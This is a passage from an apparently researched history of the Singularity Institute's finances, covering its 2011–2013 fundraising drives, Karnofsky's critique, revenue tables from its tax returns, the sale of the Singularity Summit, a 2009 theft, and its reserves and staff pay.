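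SIAI's supporters took the criticism well. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Holden Karnofsky*, the post became the site's most upvoted article. In the comments, Muehlhauser said that some of the objections were correct, especially those about the institute's past competence, and that the rest were incorrect but SIAI had never clearly answered them in its writing. He argued that the institute was changing quickly, and Karnofsky had already expressed a generally positive view of its new leadership. Several people now checked its bank accounts regularly. When Muehlhauser phoned SIAI's advisers, most said that nobody from the institute had asked them for advice before.

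Yudkowsky said that SIAI could not have made these improvements on the budgets of earlier years. Muehlhauser disagreed, pointing out that many of them had cost very little and that a beginner's guide to running a nonprofit recommended several. Yudkowsky then explained that the money had kept SIAI going through years of weak management, until it could take a chance on paying Muehlhauser. On that account, the gifts of 2011 were useful mainly because they helped SIAI find a better manager, which SIAI had not promised in its appeal.

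### The drives after the critique

The next drive began less than two months later, with a higher cap. MIRI (2012) names Tallinn, Tomer Kagan, Alexei Andreev and Brandon Reinhart as the backers who put up $150,000. Reinhart was the reader who had examined SIAI's tax returns. The drive stood at $70,000 when a reminder appeared on LessWrong. MIRI's *August 2012 Newsletter* (2012) reports that it reached the cap on the evening of 29 July.

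In this appeal, SIAI responded to several earlier complaints. It had put its tax returns and a conflict-of-interest policy on its website, and it now linked to *How to Purchase AI Risk Reduction*, a series on what it might do with more money. In the newsletter, it reported more peer-reviewed publications in 2012 than in all previous years combined. Muehlhauser admitted that SIAI was somewhat behind its plan, largely because it had put so much work into the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a training organisation it was about to spin off. One donor gave twice as much as in earlier drives, partly because of SIAI's attitude towards Karnofsky's criticisms. There is no sign that the critique reduced giving, though SIAI might have raised more without it.

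Neither the match nor the critique can have mattered much to some donors. Robin Powell had given $200 a month since August 2004, sometimes borrowing from friends to get by, and told the newsletter that no task was more important than preventing human extinction. Powell's donations totaled about $20,000, the eighth-largest amount on SIAI's public donor list.

MIRI (2012) names eight backers of the winter 2012–13 drive, six of whom had also backed the summer 2011 drive. By then SIAI had sold the Summit and separated from CFAR, and it told donors it would "pivot to research". One of the backers, Mihály Bárász, had been among the four participants in a week-long SIAI workshop on Friendly AI. Most of the proceeds from the Summit went into a separate fund for Friendly AI researchers, so SIAI still needed donations for its running costs.

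Large gifts supplied much of the money. In the comments on LessWrong's *2012 Winter Fundraiser for the Singularity Institute* (2012), two people reported giving $20,000 each, together more than a third of the cap, while another gave $20. One of the two large donors, a programmer whose hobby had unexpectedly become a business, had already given $110,000 that year.

CFAR was raising money at the same time, and a reader asked which of the two needed it more. Yudkowsky thought that a dollar probably did somewhat more good at CFAR, but that donors could almost flip a coin to choose, since SIAI was already supporting CFAR. He added that if one ran out of matching money, donors should probably give to the other. The reader gave $250 to SIAI. MIRI's *2012 Winter Matching Challenge a Success!* (2013) reports that the drive reached its $115,000 cap by the extended deadline of 20 January.

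The next winter, Thiel offered three dollars for every dollar from new large donors, and MIRI's *Winter 2013 Fundraiser Completed!* (2013) credits ten such donors with helping to finish the drive three weeks early. MIRI (2025) sought $6 million in its 2025 fundraiser, its first in six years. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn largely finances, offered to match donations one-for-one up to $1.6 million. MIRI received the full match and $1.8 million from donors.

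## What the tax returns show, 2006 to 2012

SIAI's revenue grew by almost 80% between 2010 and 2012, but a fifth of the 2012 total came from a one-off sale. Without that sale, the institute would have run a small deficit for the second year in a row.

| Year | Revenue | Contributions | Program service revenue | Expenses | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | – | – | $0 | – | – |
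| 2007 | – | at least $323,000 | – | – | – |
| 2008 | – | – | – | – | – |
| 2009 | – | – | – | – | about $169,602 |
| 2010 | $914,898 | $756,002 | $158,891 | $644,669 | $439,831 |
| 2011 | $946,356 | $664,211 | $282,134 | $955,744 | $430,443 |
| 2012 | $1,633,946 | $1,006,055 | $295,086 | $1,314,099 | $752,290 |

The figures for 2010 to 2012 come from ProPublica, which has only scans of the earlier returns, with no extracted totals. Dashes mark the missing figures. Reinhart's *SIAI* dates the first program service revenue to 2007, so there was none in 2006. It also lists three large gifts for 2007, and their total is the minimum for that year's contributions. The net assets for 2009 are the 2010 figure minus the 2010 surplus of $270,229.

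Reinhart also reports that contributions rose steadily over the missing years, with a marked increase from 2006, when the first big donors appeared. SIAI ran a surplus every year except 2008. It spent less in 2009 than in 2008, although it held a larger Summit and started the Visiting Fellows programme. Little of this money accumulated, partly because of the theft in 2009. SIAI began 2006 with about $95,000 and ended 2009 with about $170,000.

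### Spending catches up with giving

Contributions fell by about 12% in 2011, although that year included the last weeks of the Tallinn-Evans challenge, the whole summer drive and the first days of the winter drive. The fall may be due to the timing of donations. Contributions in 2010 and 2011 would have been equal if $46,000 of the Tallinn-Evans money had arrived in January instead of December. The Thiel Foundation's offer to its dinner guests in December 2010 may also have raised the 2010 total.

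The timing of the winter drives also inflated the 51% rise in contributions in 2012. Most of the money from the winter 2011–12 drive arrived after New Year and so counted toward 2012. The next winter's drive opened three weeks earlier in December, which gave it more time to collect gifts before the year ended.

Spending rose more steadily, by 48% in 2011 and 37% in 2012. Expenses minus program service revenue, a rough measure of what donors had to cover, came to $486,000 in 2010, $674,000 in 2011 and $1,019,000 in 2012. The 2010 figure is close to the $500,000 a year that SIAI's staff described to Karnofsky in February 2011, so the staff were probably leaving out the Summit and its income.

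Donors gave $270,000 more than SIAI needed in 2010. Part of that surplus was probably Tallinn-Evans money, which SIAI intended for its work in 2011. Donors gave about $9,000 less than it needed in 2011 and about $13,000 less in 2012. SIAI was therefore growing about as fast as donations allowed, and the successful drives of 2011 and 2012 paid for that growth without adding to its savings.

### What the Summit earned

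The Summit began as an expense. Admission to the first one was free, and the second, in 2007, cost $101,577, about four fifths of what Thiel gave SIAI that year. According to *SIAI*, the institute began charging for registration and accepting sponsors in 2008. However, Clarium had co-sponsored the first Summit, and program service revenue began in 2007. That revenue may have come from the 2007 Summit or from another source.

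Costs rose every year, but fees and sponsorship kept pace, and Reinhart reports that the 2010 Summit made a surplus. Reinhart was writing before the 2010 return was available, so the claim probably came from SIAI's staff. If it is right, the event cost less than the $158,891 that SIAI recorded as program service revenue that year.

Program service revenue is gross income, before expenses such as the hall and the speakers' travel. It rose by 78% in 2011 and another 5% in 2012, but profits may not have risen. Some of the revenue may have come from the rationality courses SIAI also ran in those years, if SIAI charged for them. The Summit and the courses must account for nearly all of it, since program service revenue fell to $1,203 in 2013, when SIAI no longer had either.

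Expenses also fell in 2013. SIAI spent $612,000 less than in 2012, while its program service revenue fell by only $294,000. If the whole saving came from the Summit and CFAR, the two had cost about twice what they earned. But SIAI was also supporting CFAR and cutting back other outreach, so the comparison does not prove that the Summit lost money, though it does make a large profit unlikely. MIRI's *September 2012 Newsletter* (2012) lists the Summit first among the activities that SIAI was pursuing "thanks to our successful summer fundraiser", which is an odd way to describe an event that was subsidising the rest of the institute.

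The Summit probably roughly broke even, as a LessWrong reader had remarked the previous winter. If so, program services brought in 30% of SIAI's 2011 revenue but paid for almost none of its research. Reinhart still valued the Summit highly because it publicised SIAI's concerns and brought possible donors together at little or no net cost. Some of the contributions in the table may have come from people who first encountered SIAI there.

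### The sale of the Summit

Singularity University (2012), a separate organisation that taught courses on new technology, announced on 6 December 2012 that it had acquired the Summit. SIAI's 2012 return includes $332,324 from sales of assets, a line that was zero in 2010 and 2011.

The summary figures do not show what SIAI sold, but most or all of the amount almost certainly came from the Summit. The dates match, and SIAI had little else to sell for such a sum, since its total assets at the end of 2011 were only $439,304. Charities report the gain on this line after subtracting what the asset cost. SIAI had built the Summit itself and would have had little cost to subtract, so $332,324 is probably close to what it received that year.

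The full price may have been higher. ProPublica lists another $365,806 from sales of assets in 2013. SIAI gave up its name in the deal, and by August 2013 Singularity University was also running SIAI's former website address, singularity.org, according to Timelines. The 2013 money could therefore be a second instalment, which would bring the total to about $698,000. But in 2014 SIAI had a loss of $129,329 on the same line, so by then it was selling assets that could lose value, such as investments. Some of the 2013 gain may have come from similar sales.

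The 2012 surplus of $319,847, the largest in the table, was smaller than the $332,324 gain from the sale, and most of the proceeds went into a separate fund for Friendly AI researchers. If SIAI had put the whole gain into that fund, it would have had about $420,000 left for everything else, slightly less than a year earlier.

The sale also freed SIAI's small staff from the large job of running the Summit. Willey had organised it, and MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013) links Willey's departure to the sale and a move to Michigan. One supporter, Joshua Fox, welcomed the sale, saying the Summit had always been off-topic for SIAI and suited Singularity University better.

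### How much the drives supplied

Six drives fell wholly or partly between 2010 and 2012. The last four raised $923,049, including the backers' money. The Research Challenge adds $200,000 and the Tallinn-Evans challenge $250,000, for a total of $1,373,049. Contributions over the three years came to $2,426,268, so the drives supplied at most 57% of them. Some of the Research Challenge money may have arrived in late 2009, and some of the last drive's money arrived in January 2013. Without those two drives, the total is $943,049, or 39%. The true share should lie between 39% and 57% if the backers paid in full and fairly promptly. Neither figure includes money from Thiel's dinner in December 2010.

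The range is much wider for a single year. In 2011 the summer drive brought in $250,000, and the winter drive had collected about $20,000 by late December. Together they make up 41% of the year's contributions. If all the Tallinn-Evans money also counted towards 2011, and the $40,000 reported for the winter drive in mid-January had all arrived by the end of December, the share would be 81%. Neither extreme is likely, but the returns don't show where between them the true share falls.

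These percentages count all the money that came in through drives, including money people would have given anyway. If bentarm was right that the backers would have given anyway, their half should not count. Other donors gave $543,049, or 22% of contributions, in the four drives that fell entirely within the three years. Some of that would have come anyway too. Rain, for example, was giving a fixed share of a year's income and gave most of it during a drive. On the other hand, a drive may have found new donors who later gave in ordinary months, and the calculation leaves out those later gifts.

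### The largest donors

The three large gifts of 2007 came from Thiel, Zahra and Cartmell. The table doesn't give total contributions for that year, so their exact combined share is unknown, but *SIAI* describes them as most of the year's public support, Reinhart's term for contributions. If "most" means more than half, the total was below $646,000, and Thiel's $125,000 was between 19% and 39% of it. The three gifts would have made up 81% of a $400,000 total or 65% of a $500,000 total. Large donors as a group may have given a larger share, because Reinhart's list of big gifts is not exhaustive.

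SIAI still depended heavily on a few people three years later. Its staff told Karnofsky that Thiel had given $250,000 in the past year, which equals a third of all contributions in 2010. Tallinn and Evans put up another $125,000 that winter. Together, the three provided an amount equal to about half of the 2010 total, although some of their money belongs to the 2011 accounts.

Reinhart had expected to find a charity supported by many small donors, but later wrote of this prediction, "I must have been out to lunch." SIAI's staff said 2010 had been their best year yet for the number of donors. Reinhart thought the donor base was broadening but did not expect the institute to become independent of its largest supporters.

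### The theft of 2009

SIAI reported on its 2009 return that a contractor had misappropriated $118,803, which it discovered in November. The loss was more than donors gave in the Research Challenge that followed. Without the loss, SIAI would have ended the year with about $288,000 instead of $170,000.

Published accounts of the theft differ in some details. A police notice from December 2009 put the loss at $51,000, so SIAI probably found more money missing as it went through its records. Muehlhauser later attributed the theft to two former employees, but the return mentions one contractor.

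Willey had uncovered the theft as an intern. Timelines records that SIAI hired Willey as chief compliance officer that December, partly for this reason, and made Willey chief operating officer the following April. A commenter on *SIAI* who knew the institute's affairs said that board members could also view the bank accounts online at any time and reviewed the transactions at monthly meetings. SIAI had also pressed criminal charges, partly to deter others from stealing.

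Some readers were unhappy with how little SIAI had told them. One suspected it of keeping quiet out of embarrassment and asked for the police report and the contractor's name. Another asked how SIAI would protect dangerous AI code if it could not protect a bank account. Others replied that SIAI kept its AI work separate from its other programmes, that Yudkowsky was more often accused of too much secrecy than too little, and that the institute was not yet building anything dangerous. These replies are fair, but SIAI's failure to notice the loss of $118,803 gave donors a reason to check its other precautions.

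In July 2012 Muehlhauser reported that SIAI had won stipulated judgments (court judgments on terms the parties had agreed) requiring both people to repay everything they had taken. SIAI had received only several thousand dollars by then. Outside scrutiny of the accounts gave donors better protection. MIRI has posted an independent accountant's report for every year from 2012 to 2023. The early reports are reviews, which involve less checking than an audit, and full audits began with the 2016 accounts.

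### Reserves and pay

Reinhart judged SIAI's finances sound but noted that it could not have survived a year without new money. That remained true throughout the period. Net assets equalled 68% of the year's spending at the end of 2010, 45% at the end of 2011 and 57% at the end of 2012, though part of the 2012 money was already set aside for researchers. Reinhart wanted SIAI to build up a year's reserves to protect it against a fall in donations and let it hire good people when it found them. SIAI had more than a year's reserves by the end of 2013, with $1.78 million in net assets against $702,000 in spending.

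Officers' pay jumped in 2006 and then fell for several years while SIAI added programmes, which Reinhart took as a sign of careful management. Yudkowsky's salary was an exception. It rose by 20% in 2008, and the 2009 return lists about $95,000. Yudkowsky explained that the payroll company had paid January 2010's salary a month early. If the total covers thirteen months, the yearly salary was about $88,000, compared with the $70,000 Reinhart had expected. Reinhart still thought a software developer of Yudkowsky's ability could earn more in industry.

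The decline in officers' pay did not last. ProPublica lists executive compensation of $201,200 in 2010, $293,547 in 2011 and $239,592 in 2012. Other staff received no salaries in 2010 and $188,729 in 2012. By 2012, then, SIAI was paying a larger staff, and officers' pay had fallen from 31% of spending to 18%.

Reinhart admitted to no longer being neutral by the end of the review. Reinhart had decided to donate because of the returns, but could not tell from them whether SIAI's research was good. Reinhart asked the institute to break down its programme spending in more detail, tell donors what its researchers were working on, and identify work it would start at once with more money.
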